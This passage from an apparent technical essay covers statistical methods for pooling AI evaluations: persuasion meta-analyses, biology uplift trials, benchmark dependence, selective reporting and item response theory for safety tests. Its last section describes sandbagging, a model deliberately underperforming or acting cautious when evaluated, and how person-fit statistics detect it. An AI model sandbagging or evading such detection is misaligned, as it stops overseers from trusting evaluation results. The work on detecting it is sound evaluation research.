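Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the AI model, the format (a single message or a conversation) and the topic explained the variation between studies. None did so significantly on its own, but together they explained 82% of it and reduced I² to 36%.

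This evidence is much weaker than it sounds. The combined analysis estimates six coefficients from 12 results, which come from seven papers. In the paper's list of studies, each of the seven has a different combination of the three features, and all results from the same paper share one combination. The analysis is therefore in effect fitting six coefficients to seven averages, and it would fit them closely even if the features had nothing to do with persuasion.

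The largest coefficient puts single messages 0.49 below conversations. Only GPT-4 appears in both formats, and its conversations were about politics while its single messages were about health. The fitted values are 0.22 for the conversations and −0.05 for the single messages, a gap of 0.27. The analysis adds another 0.22 to adjust for topic, because health messages did better than political ones in the papers on GPT-3. A general claim about conversation therefore depends largely on comparing four papers that differed in many other ways.

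The combined analysis also ranks GPT-3 above GPT-4, and GPT-4 above Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. This order is possible, but it is close to the reverse of what most people would expect. The paper warns that the analysis may be overfitted. It also counts seven single-message results in one place and eight in another. With so few results, recoding one could noticeably change the coefficients.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

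Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) reached a very different conclusion in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after talking to an AI or a human, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

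| Persuader | Change in agreement compared with control |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI, all models combined | about 12.9 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence relative to the control group, and professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

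Whether these results conflict with the meta-analysis depends partly on how an analyst standardizes them. The AI's lead over random members of the public was 8.2 points. An analyst could divide this by the standard deviation of people's ratings, or by the standard deviation that remains after accounting for their initial ratings. If these were, hypothetically, 30 and 15 points, the standardized difference would be 0.27 or 0.55, respectively. The 0.27 figure is within the range that the older studies suggest for a new one. Hölbling and colleagues used whatever statistics each paper reported, so their 12 results may not all be standardized the same way.

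The experiments also gave the AI better conditions. In seven of the 12 older comparisons, it wrote a single message. Hackenburg and colleagues let it hold a conversation, usually for about 14 minutes, and told it to use the strategy that had worked best in earlier research. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When they limited its replies to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). This fits the older finding of rough equality, since a short message gives an AI little chance to use its speed.

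Format can't be the whole explanation, though. Two of the older results, with nearly half of all the participants, came from political conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the combined analysis, the AI's advantage in those conversations was about −0.02. Better models, better prompts or a different human comparison must account for some of the change.

The size of the effect also depends on when researchers measure it. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI's lead over humans had therefore shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. A meta-analyst who mixed immediate and delayed outcomes would find heterogeneity unrelated to the persuaders.

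The two results are compatible because they measure different things. The meta-analysis estimates how AI performed across the models and formats that researchers happened to study up to early 2025. The newer experiments come closer to measuring a dangerous capability because they tried to draw out the AI's full ability, so they are a better basis for assessing the risk from current models.

### How a pooled estimate expires

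In medicine, a drug tested in 2015 is still the same drug in 2025, so old trials remain informative. "AI" refers to a changing set of models. If the true advantage of AI rises by b per year, a pooled average falls short of the current value by roughly

b × (average age of the models in the pool),

where the average uses the same weights as the meta-analysis. With an invented rise of 0.10 per year and models that are two years old on average, the pooled estimate is 0.20 too low.

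Five of the 12 persuasion results involved GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the newest model in the pool was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By the time the meta-analysis appeared, Hackenburg and colleagues had started testing newer models.

Even with a trend fitted to them, the older results wouldn't have clearly predicted a large AI advantage a year later. When Hölbling and colleagues added studies in order of date, the average moved from slightly favouring humans to about zero. But later studies also used more conversations, so the change may not reflect better models. Compared with GPT-4, the estimates were 0.06 lower for GPT-3 models and 0.10 lower for Claude, with intervals wide enough to allow a substantial difference in either direction.

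One partial remedy is to pool the human and AI results separately, each against a control group. Human persuasiveness probably changes slowly, so an estimate such as 8.3 points for elite debaters could stay useful for years. Researchers would then need to rerun only the AI and control groups when a new model came out. They would have to use the same issues, outcome and kind of participant each time, and analysts would have to date the AI estimate. The current AI estimate of 12.9 points already averages over models from ChatGPT-4o to GPT-5.4, and it will go out of date too.

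### Eight weeks in a biology laboratory

The trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant difference between novices with and without language models in completing the core steps for building a virus. The participants, mostly undergraduates, worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They got safety training and a short course on using language models, but no protocols. The models' safety classifiers were switched off. The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

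The five tasks were accurate pipetting, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three made up the core sequence. The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, but no difference was statistically significant among all the participants. Growing cells came closest to significance, with a success rate of 69% with models against 55% without.

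The trial was too small to answer its main question. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Actual rates were near 6%, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Partial progress gives more information than completion. The group with language models was ahead on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but these leads are not independent because the steps within a task are cumulative. Anyone who reaches the fifth step has passed the first four, so an early lead tends to carry forward. In a statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps, the probability that language models helped was 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

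### Partial pooling of the five tasks

Partial pooling is a compromise between estimating the effect on each task separately, which gives noisy estimates, and assuming that the effect is the same on every task, which is probably false. It treats the true effects as draws from a common distribution and pulls each estimate toward the average, with noisier estimates moving further.

If the true effects have variance s² around their average, and a task's own estimate has sampling variance v, the partially pooled estimate gives that task's own result a weight of

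s² / (s² + v)

and gives the average the rest. The table applies this to the trial's success rates, using log-odds ratios and assuming s = 0.3. It is a simplified version of the analysis by Hong and colleagues, who also allowed for differences in skill between participants.

| Task | With models | Internet only | Odds ratio | Odds ratio after partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.30 | 1.36 |
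| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | 1.79 | 1.55 |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.82 | 1.17 |
| Producing virus | 18% | 12% | 1.65 | 1.46 |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.65 | 1.44 |

For assembling DNA, v is 0.19, so the task's own result gets a weight of 0.09/0.28, or about a third. Its log-odds ratio moves from −0.20 most of the way to the average of 0.33, ending at 0.16 (an odds ratio of 1.17). The apparent disadvantage becomes an apparent advantage entirely because of the results on the other tasks.

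Partial pooling also changed the trial's main result. The observed risk ratio for completing the core sequence was 0.79, but the partially pooled estimate was 1.32, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 0.69 to 2.35. For a new task of the same general kind, the estimate was 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary from Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, puts the likely effect between 0.69 and 2.4 times, which matches the partially pooled interval. The completion results alone, based on nine people who finished the sequence, support only a much wider interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

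Borrowing information this way makes sense if, before seeing the results, the analyst had no reason to expect models to help more on one task than another. The trial gives some reason to doubt this assumption. In the participants' transcripts, models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong reagents for assembling DNA. If models were less useful for assembling DNA, partial pooling overstates their effect on an essential step. The results for pipetting and measuring RNA, which are outside the core sequence, also helped raise that estimate.

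The tasks also weren't independent, because participants could attempt virus production only after they had succeeded in growing cells, and more participants with model access got that far. Among those who did, 14 of 53 (26%) with model access and 9 of 42 (21%) without it went on to produce the virus. Part of the advantage in virus production therefore comes from the advantage in growing cells, and pooling the two tasks counts that part twice.

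Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing the data, and it predicted held-out results only slightly better than a version without pooling across tasks. The estimate of 1.32 is a reasonable summary for someone who thinks the tasks have much in common. It doesn't overturn the main result, and both results are consistent with models making no difference.

### Whether the biology trials can be combined

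At least two other controlled trials from 2025 and 2026 tested novices. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory to make harmless bacteria produce a protein. Three of the five with ChatGPT o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After two attempts, four with ChatGPT and three without it had succeeded. Experts helped participants who got stuck, which could have hidden or exaggerated the AI's effect.

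*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested 57 people on eight sets of written and computer-based problems. It describes participants with access to models as 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, or about 3.5 times as high. The advantage disappeared on one set of problems, for which both groups received the key scientific paper. The researchers suspect this was because participants didn't have to search for the paper, which would mean that some of the models' benefit on the other sets came from help with finding information.

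A random-effects analysis of all three trials gives a pooled odds ratio of about 2.5 (95% interval 0.7 to 8.8), using core completion from the large laboratory trial and first attempts from the small one. This estimate is of little use because it averages the effect on answering questions with the effect on carrying out procedures.

Pooling only the two laboratory trials is easier to defend but adds little. The odds ratio for core completion in the large trial is 0.78. Adding the ten people from the Los Alamos pilot with ordinary precision weights changes it to 1.14, which reverses the direction of an estimate based on 153 participants. The interval, 0.3 to 3.9, is so wide that neither number means much. The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty, since most of the Los Alamos control group eventually succeeded but hardly anyone in the larger trial completed the core sequence.

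Written planning studies are better suited to a separate pool. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus, compared with using the internet alone. This resembles the result for written problems, though writing a workable protocol is harder than choosing correct answers. Analysts would also need to analyze novices and trained scientists separately, because the benefit may depend on what users already know, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

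All of these estimates are becoming outdated. The large laboratory trial began with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4. By late 2026, according to a review by MCNAIR, Anthropic was treating several of its models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training with known biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic uses that judgment to decide on safeguards, and it doesn't show what a repeat of the trial would find.

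GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running such trials every six months. Repeating one protocol would produce results similar enough to pool, but collecting enough data would still be slow. With a completion rate of 6.6% in the control group, researchers need about 320 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, which would take about four trials the size of the first. The fourth would start 18 months after the first, and by then participants would be using different models.

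## Dependent results and selective reporting

Automated benchmarks produce results far faster than trials with human participants, so a meta-analyst may start with hundreds of scores. But many repeat the same information, and evaluators may have left other scores unpublished. The usual pooling formulas assume that neither happens.

### How much information fifty results contain

Results can depend on each other in several ways. Developers often build many models by further training one base model, so the models share most of their training data. Different studies use the same items and the same judge. One laboratory may publish dozens of scores produced with the same software. The choice of models is also narrow. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gathered more than 200,000 published results into one database and found that five companies had made 23 of the 24 most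 frequently evaluated systems.

Suppose an analyst averages k results with equal variances, and the errors in any two of them have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average is 1 + (k − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent results. Statisticians call this multiplier the design effect, and dividing by it gives the number of independent results that would be equally informative:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

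Fifty results correlated at 0.3 have an effective number of 50/15.7, or about 3.2. An analyst who treated them as independent would report a standard error about a quarter of the correct size. Collecting more results of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is about 3.3 here.

The pattern of dependence matters as well as its strength. If the 50 results came from five laboratories with ten each, and errors were correlated at 0.3 only within a laboratory, each laboratory's results would be equivalent to 10/3.7 = 2.7 independent results, for a total of 13.5.

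Dependence can make a comparison between two models more precise. Suppose two models attempt the same 100 tasks and each model's average score has a standard error of 3 points. If their results on the tasks are uncorrelated, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 4.2 points. If the results correlate at 0.8, because the same tasks are hard for both models, that standard error falls to 1.9 points.

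### Repeated runs of the same tasks

Evaluators of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using software tools, often run each task several times. For M tasks with N runs each, the variance of the average success rate is

B/M + W/(MN),

where B is the variance of the true success probabilities between tasks and W is the average variance of a single run within a task. More runs reduce only the second part.

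Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, use simulated data to show that treating repeated runs of the same task as independent understates the standard error. They drew success probabilities for 20 tasks uniformly between 0 and 1 and simulated 20 runs of each. The average success rate was 48%. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave a standard error of 0.025, while accounting for which runs shared a task gave 0.073. The 400 runs were therefore about as informative as single runs of 47 different tasks. Even unlimited runs of the same 20 tasks would reduce the standard error only to about 0.071.

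The right standard error depends on the claim. For a claim about those 20 tasks alone, it is 0.020, because differences between tasks then add no error. A claim about a dangerous capability usually covers a wider population of tasks, so 0.073 is more appropriate. That figure assumes that the tasks are independent draws from the population. Milletarì and Kundu warn that this may not hold if a benchmark's designers chose the tasks deliberately, and that more runs can't correct an unrepresentative selection.

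### Results grouped within studies

A three-level model handles studies that report many results each. Rohde, Klingwort and Borgs (2025), in *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models*, used one to pool 195 accuracies from 20 studies of programs that classify the sentiment of tweets. Each study contributed between 2 and 39 results. The model is

observed result = overall average + study effect + result effect + sampling error.

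The study effect is the same for every result in a study, and the result effect is specific to one result. An ordinary random-effects analysis would combine both variances in a single τ², the variance of true results.

Rohde and colleagues transformed the accuracies to a scale on which sampling variance depends only on the number of tweets. On that scale, the variance was 0.020 between studies and 0.008 between results within a study. About 71% of the variation was therefore between studies, and two results from the same study had a correlation of about 0.71. Studies had just under ten results on average, so the design effect is about 7, and the 195 accuracies carry about as much information as 27 independent ones.

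The average accuracy was 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 75% to 85%. Treating all 195 results as independent would have narrowed the interval to about 78% to 82%.

The grouping also limits which differences an analyst can explain. Studies often compared several algorithms on the same data, so meta-regression could estimate the algorithm's effect fairly well. In the model with every study feature, neural networks beat classical methods by 0.106 on the transformed scale (0.060 to 0.153), or about eight percentage points at an accuracy of 80%. The number of sentiment categories, however, appears to have been constant within each study. Its estimated effect was −0.26, with an interval of −3.8 to 3.2, although the entire scale runs only from 0 to 1.57. The model had 29 coefficients, but for a feature that never varies within a study, the 195 results amount to only 20 observations. An analyst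 would have the same problem estimating the effect of the safety judge if every laboratory used a single judge for all its tests.

The three-level model still treats sampling errors within a study as independent, even though they are correlated when a study tests ten models on the same requests. An unusually easy set of requests raises all ten success rates. An analyst needs the correlations between the errors to correct for this directly, but can rarely work them out from published scores.

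Robust variance estimation, which Larry Hedges, Elizabeth Tipton and Matthew Johnson introduced to meta-analysis in 2010, doesn't require knowing the correlations between errors within a study. It adds up each study's deviations from the overall average, squares each total, and calculates the standard error from the squares. If errors within a study tend to have the same sign, they accumulate in that study's total instead of cancelling.

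Suppose five laboratories test ten models each, and their average attack success rates are 10%, 14%, 16%, 20% and 30%. The overall average is 18%, and the laboratories' squared differences from it add up to 232. With equal weights and a standard correction for the small number of laboratories, the robust standard error is √(232/(5 × 4)), or 3.4 points. If the results within each laboratory have a standard deviation of 5 points, treating all 50 results as independent gives a standard error of only 1.2 points. The 95% interval is 9% to 27% with the robust method and 16% to 20% if the results are treated as independent.

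Both methods assume that the studies are independent, which they are not if laboratories share judges or test descendants of the same base model. An analyst can account for this dependence by adding effects for the judge and the base model, provided that there are several judges and several base models, each used by several laboratories.

### Choosing what to report

Researchers who invent an attack have an incentive to publish when it works, and developers have an incentive to publish the tests on which their models look safe. Both can choose the test settings.

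Choosing which settings to report can create a large gap between published results even when every number is accurate. Suppose a model's true success rate is 30% under all of ten settings, and a laboratory tries 100 requests under each. By chance alone, the highest of the ten observed rates will be about 37% on average, and the lowest about 23%. If an attack paper reported the highest rate and the developer reported the lowest, their results for the same model would differ by about 14 points.

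An outsider could detect such choices by comparing a report with a plan the evaluators registered in advance. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiled documentation for 635 benchmarks, and none of the records contained a link to such a plan.

Meta-analysts usually have to look for indirect signs of missing results. One way is to use a funnel plot, which shows each result against its standard error. Precise results should lie close to the average, with imprecise ones scattered evenly on both sides. If researchers withhold small studies with disappointing results, one side of the funnel will be sparse.

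Egger's test, published in 1997, turns this into a regression:

result = a + b × standard error.

A slope b that differs clearly from zero means that less precise studies have systematically different results. Some analysts also use the intercept a, the predicted result of a study with no sampling error, as a corrected average. For example, if success rates are near 20% in tests with a standard error of 1 percentage point and near 30% in tests with a standard error of 5 points, the slope is 2.5 and the corrected rate is 17.5%.

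This test can mislead when the results are rates, because the standard error of a rate depends on the rate itself. With 100 attempts, it is 2.2 percentage points for a rate of 5% and 5.0 for a rate of 50%. High rates therefore look less precise, and the funnel plot is lopsided even if every result is public. On the log-odds scale, low rates look less precise instead, with a standard error of 0.46 at 5% and 0.20 at 50%. Rohde and colleagues used a transformation that avoids this problem. Replacing the standard error with a measure based only on sample size also avoids it.

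Sample size may not help much either in detecting selective reporting. Studies that all use the same 100 requests have the same sample size, so a regression on sample size has no slope to estimate. Where sizes differ, a team testing only 50 requests may be able to make more attempts at each one, which raises the success rate for a reason unrelated to publication.

### Selection models

A selection model estimates how the chance of publication depends on the result. Suppose 100 studies compare a new attack with an old one, the new attack's true advantage is 5 points in every study, and each study has a standard error of 5 points. A result is statistically significant if the observed advantage exceeds 9.8 points. About 17 studies will exceed that, averaging 12.5 points, and the other 83 will average 3.5 points.

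If all 17 significant results and a fifth of the others are published, the published average is 8 points. The number of published results also drops suddenly just below 9.8 points. A selection model uses that drop to estimate that only a fifth of the nonsignificant results were published. In effect, it counts each published nonsignificant result five times, which brings the average back to 5 points.

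The method becomes much less reliable when true results vary a lot. Suppose the new attack's true advantage still averages 5 points but has a standard deviation of 10 points between studies, and half of the nonsignificant results are published. The published average is again 8 points, and half of the published results are significant. If every result were published and the true average were 8 points, with the same overall spread, 44% of results would be significant. In a set of 30 studies, that is 13 significant results instead of 15, so it would be hard to tell a true average of 5 points from one of 8.

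Selection models also need the right rule for which results get published. Many attack papers report no significance test, and a new attack may be more publishable if it beats the best previous success rate. In that case, a model with a cutoff at statistical significance would be wrong about which results are missing.

Assuming several strengths of selection is often more honest than estimating one. In the first example, the corrected average is 6.5 points if nonsignificant results are half as likely to be published as significant ones, and 5 points if they are a fifth as likely. The estimate can't fall below 3.5 points, the average of the published nonsignificant results, however strong the selection is. This lower limit holds only if publication depends on significance alone.

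### What published scores leave out

To account for dependence and selection, an analyst needs more than a model's name and its score.

| Information | Why an analyst needs it |
|---|---|
| Number of successes, requests and attempts per request | To calculate sampling error and identify the estimand |
| Exact model version and its base model | To group related models |
| Items, judge and test software | To find errors that studies share |
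| Randomness setting, length limit and prompt | To tell whether two results are comparable |
| Who ran the test, and when | To separate developers' results from outsiders' and allow for trends |
| Every planned test, including unreported ones | To measure selective reporting |

Most details of how evaluations were run are missing from the public record. Batzner and colleagues found that 98% of the results in their database don't identify the service that ran the model. When they averaged the rates for 31 reporting formats, the randomness setting and the limit on response length each appeared in 23% of results, and the number of samples behind an uncertainty estimate appeared in 30%.

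Such details can change scores substantially. The early language model LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on the knowledge test MMLU in one report and 48.8 in another. The difference came from the evaluation harness, the software that sends the questions and scores the answers.

Batzner and colleagues also reran three models on fourteen benchmarks and compared the scores item by item with the official records. On one reasoning benchmark, the official responses from the model Pythia were empty and scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low scores. On another, the same instructions selected different items in the rerun than in the official run. An empty response would be especially misleading in a safety test, because a judge could easily count it as a refusal.

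Reuel and colleagues examined a collection of about 102,000 results that overlaps with this database. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one of the few settings needed to repeat a test. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, outsiders gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average and developers gave 0.0%. Some developers may have described their settings in places the database didn't capture.

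Comparisons between laboratories were also rare. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. In 181 cases, different organizations had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark, and 94 (51.9%) differed by more than a 5% threshold. This share is worrying, but the threshold ignores sampling error. If two organizations each drew their own 100 items and the true score was 80%, chance alone would produce a gap of more than five points 38% of the time. Such gaps would be less common if they used the same items.

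The findings are somewhat more reassuring for safety benchmarks, where developers were the only source for 0.8% of results, compared with 15.1% for agent benchmarks. But many dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, are tested with agents.

### Institutes that tested the same model

Joint tests by government institutes show more directly how much results differ between laboratories. In Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, their first results were 96.4%, 94.8% and 89.9%, respectively. The American and British institutes gave margins of error of only about half a percentage point.

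The American and Singaporean institutes had used the same eight worked examples in their prompts. After sharing code and transcripts, the institutes traced the gap in their scores to differences in how their software extracted answers and limited response length. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, and the standard deviation between the institutes fell from 3.4 points to 0.9. If they had published separately, a meta-analyst probably could not have found the cause and would have counted the error as true variation.

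The institutes also tested reading comprehension with SQuAD2.0, which includes questions that the text doesn't answer. This time they wrote different prompts on purpose.

| Institute | Prompting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Basic instructions, no examples | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Basic instructions, four examples | 77.5 |
| United States | Detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |

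All three scores are correct. The American institute spent extra time improving its prompt, so its score is closer to the model's best performance, while the other two measure performance with ordinary instructions. An average of all three would not measure either kind of performance.

Three laboratories are also too few to predict the result of a fourth. The usual 95% prediction interval runs from about 9 to well above the maximum score of 100.

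The network's third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*, three participants ran two models on hacking tasks with the same baseline settings, then varied one setting at a time. Doubling the limit on how much text an agent could process produced almost no additional successes. But the agents ran into faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. A fault in a shared environment, like the bias of a shared judge, wouldn't show up as disagreement between laboratories.

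There are fewer independent measurements than participating countries. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examines the roles of all ten member institutes in the network's three published exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models, while others contributed in different ways. Kenya, for example, wrote new tasks and annotated results in the third exercise, but there is no record of it running a model.

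The network's members have since agreed on some principles for reporting. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* says that evaluators should explain their methods and choices, include estimates of uncertainty, and state an evaluation's purpose before running it. Following these principles would fill many of the gaps in the databases. But they don't require evaluators to register every planned test, so readers still couldn't tell which tests went unreported. The pilot's participants had, however, discussed preregistration and ways to report negative results.

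## Pooling individual responses instead of published scores

An analyst who has only published scores must estimate reliability, item difficulty and dependence from outside evidence. If laboratories release every response with its verdict, the analyst can fit one statistical model to them all and estimate these quantities from the data. Medical researchers do something similar when they pool patients' records instead of the averages from each trial.

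### The two-parameter model

Item response theory, which the HarmBench audit used, gives the probability that a model passes an item as

P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b)).

As before, θ is the model's standing on the attribute, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination. The table applies the formula to three made-up items.

| Item | Model with θ = 0 | Model with θ = 1 | Model with θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
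| Easy (a = 1, b = −1) | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| Hard (a = 1, b = 1) | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| Hard and sharp (a = 3, b = 1) | 5% | 50% | 95% |

The two hard items are equally difficult for the middle model, but the sharp one separates the other two models much better. Item information, a²P(1 − P), measures this advantage. For the middle model, the sharp item provides 2.25 units and the ordinary hard item 0.25, so one sharp item provides as much information as nine ordinary hard ones.

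The standard error of θ is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. Ten sharp items give the middle model a standard error of 0.21, and ten ordinary hard items give 0.63. If θ has a standard deviation of 1 across models and the test measured all of them this precisely, the reliabilities would be 0.96 and 0.71. The analyst therefore need not borrow a reliability coefficient from another study. A single coefficient also doesn't show how precision varies with θ. For a model with θ = 3, the sharp item provides only 0.02 units of information, because the model nearly always passes it.

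### Linking studies that used different items

Suppose one laboratory tests model A on 100 easy items, and the model passes 73%. Another tests model B on 100 hard items, and the model passes 50%. A reader can't tell from these scores whether B is less safe or scored lower only because its items were harder.

Suppose both laboratories also tested model C, which passed 88% of the easy items and 50% of the hard ones. In log-odds, C scored 2.0 on the easy set and 0 on the hard set. If every item has a discrimination of 1, the hard set is 2.0 harder than the easy set. B scored 0 on the hard set, so it should score 2.0 on the easy set, a pass rate of 88%. That is better than A's 73%, although A had the higher published score.

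A single shared model gives an imprecise link because the sampling error in its two scores carries over to the comparison. In this example, B leads A by 1.0 in log-odds, with a 95% interval of about 0.1 to 1.9. Ten shared models like C would narrow the interval to about 0.4 to 1.6. If C had trained on the easy items, the link would also be biased, and more responses from C wouldn't remove the bias.

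Shared items can also link studies. If both laboratories included the same 20 items and used the same judge, the analyst could compare A and B on those items and work out how hard the other items were. If the studies shared neither items nor models, the analyst would have to assume something about the models or the tests, such as that the two sets of items are equally hard on average.

The scale is arbitrary. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) points out that adding the same number to every θ and every b leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and so does multiplying both by a positive constant and dividing every a by it. Analysts usually fix the scale by setting the sampled models' mean θ to 0 and standard deviation to 1. A model's θ then depends on which other models are in the sample, so values from two separate analyses aren't comparable until their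 scales are linked.

### Eight safety benchmarks and 192 models

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* collected responses from 192 models to eight benchmarks with 5,255 items in total, and scored them with each benchmark's usual judge. It kept 5,067 items after dropping those without valid responses and those on which every model had the same result.

They first fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark separately. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with a valid verdict on every item, to look for a few underlying dimensions that could produce the correlations between the eight sets of θ values. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%.

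| Factor | Benchmarks | Type of judge |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | Language model |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Text-similarity model, classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | String matching |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, so they rank models in nearly the same order. OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless requests that look harmful, and a model passes by answering them. Its correlations with both were between −0.77 and −0.67, so models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones as well. Refusal strictness correlated with contextual harm at 0.65 but was almost unrelated to truthfulness (0.01).

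Scores partly cancel out in an average of all eight benchmarks, because refusing more requests tends to raise a model's score on HarmBench and lower it on OR-Bench-Hard. When the researchers reversed OR-Bench-Hard before averaging, the correlation between rankings from random sets of 25 items and the ranking on the full average rose from 0.65 to 0.82. The reversed average measures strictness more consistently, but it also gives models credit for refusing harmless requests, so a regulator who wants models to be both safe and useful would still need two scores.

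The factors line up with the types of judge in the last column of the table, which casts doubt on them. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two benchmarks scored by string matching. If a model phrases its refusals unusually, string matching could misclassify them on both benchmarks, and these shared errors would raise the correlation between the two. The contextual-harm factor may therefore partly reflect the judge. Rescoring AdvBench with a language model would be a simple way to check this.

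The number of factors is also uncertain. When the researchers fitted one to four dimensions directly to the individual responses, two dimensions gave the best BIC, a criterion that penalizes extra parameters. Predictions for held-out models improved greatly with the second dimension, less with the third and only slightly with the fourth. The researchers consider it firmly established only that at least two dimensions are needed.

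They also note that random error in the θ values attenuates the observed correlations between benchmarks, so the true correlations should be somewhat stronger. Spearman's correction addresses this attenuation, which is small here because each benchmark has at least 200 items. Errors from a shared judge would instead inflate the correlations.

### Shorter and adaptive tests

Once an analyst knows which items are informative, a short test can replace a long one. The researchers built a 25-item test for each of the three factors. Compared with random tests of the same length, these tests had 24% lower error on held-out models for refusal strictness, 15% lower for truthfulness and 3% lower for contextual harm.

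An adaptive test chooses each item based on the model's earlier responses. About ten items chosen this way estimated full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than ten randomly chosen items. With 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva et al., 2026) found a similar pattern on six safety benchmarks. It adapted a method that *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) had introduced for capability tests. On AIR-Bench 2024, six adaptively chosen items out of 5,694 ranked ten held-out models almost as the full benchmark did, with an average correlation of 0.91. Six random items reached 0.73, and 38 random items reached 0.93. On HarmBench, random selection did about as well as the adaptive method, and on SafetyBench it did better once the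 tests were long enough. Much of the saving is therefore possible because the benchmarks are longer than they need to be for ranking models. A short test that ranks models well may still be too imprecise to show whether a model meets a fixed safety threshold.

Spagliardi and colleagues also report that θ separates models whose scores are bunched near the maximum. On one benchmark of 1,000 items, models with scores of 0.957 and 0.999 differed by nearly five units of θ. Some of this gap comes from the change of scale, since the same two scores are 3.8 apart in log-odds. The higher score also reflects only one failure, so its log-odds have a standard error of about 1. Item response theory can weight the few informative items properly, but it can't remove the uncertainty caused by having so few failures.

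### Detecting altered behaviour

Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms or alters its behaviour during an evaluation, can leave an improbable pattern of responses. In the table of made-up items, a model with θ = 0 has a 69% chance of passing the easy item and failing the sharp one, and a 1% chance of doing the reverse. Person-fit statistics measure how improbable a whole set of responses is, given the model's estimated θ.

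To test this, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* told models that they were being evaluated and should behave with maximum caution. It set the person-fit threshold to flag 10% of ordinary models, or about 17 of the 171 in the comparison group.

| When the model was told to be cautious | Runs | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Only in its weakest category of harm | 31 | 90% |
| Only after a trigger phrase | 30 | 97% |
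| On every item | 31 | 35% |

A model that becomes more cautious on every item looks like an ordinary model with a higher θ, so person-fit usually misses it. Comparing θ with an earlier estimate for the same model caught 84% of these runs. Together, the two tests caught 94% to 97% of runs in each condition, but they also flag at least 10% of ordinary models. The comparison works only if the model behaved normally when evaluators made the earlier estimate. The models in this experiment were only following instructions, and a model trained to avoid detection might be harder to catch.

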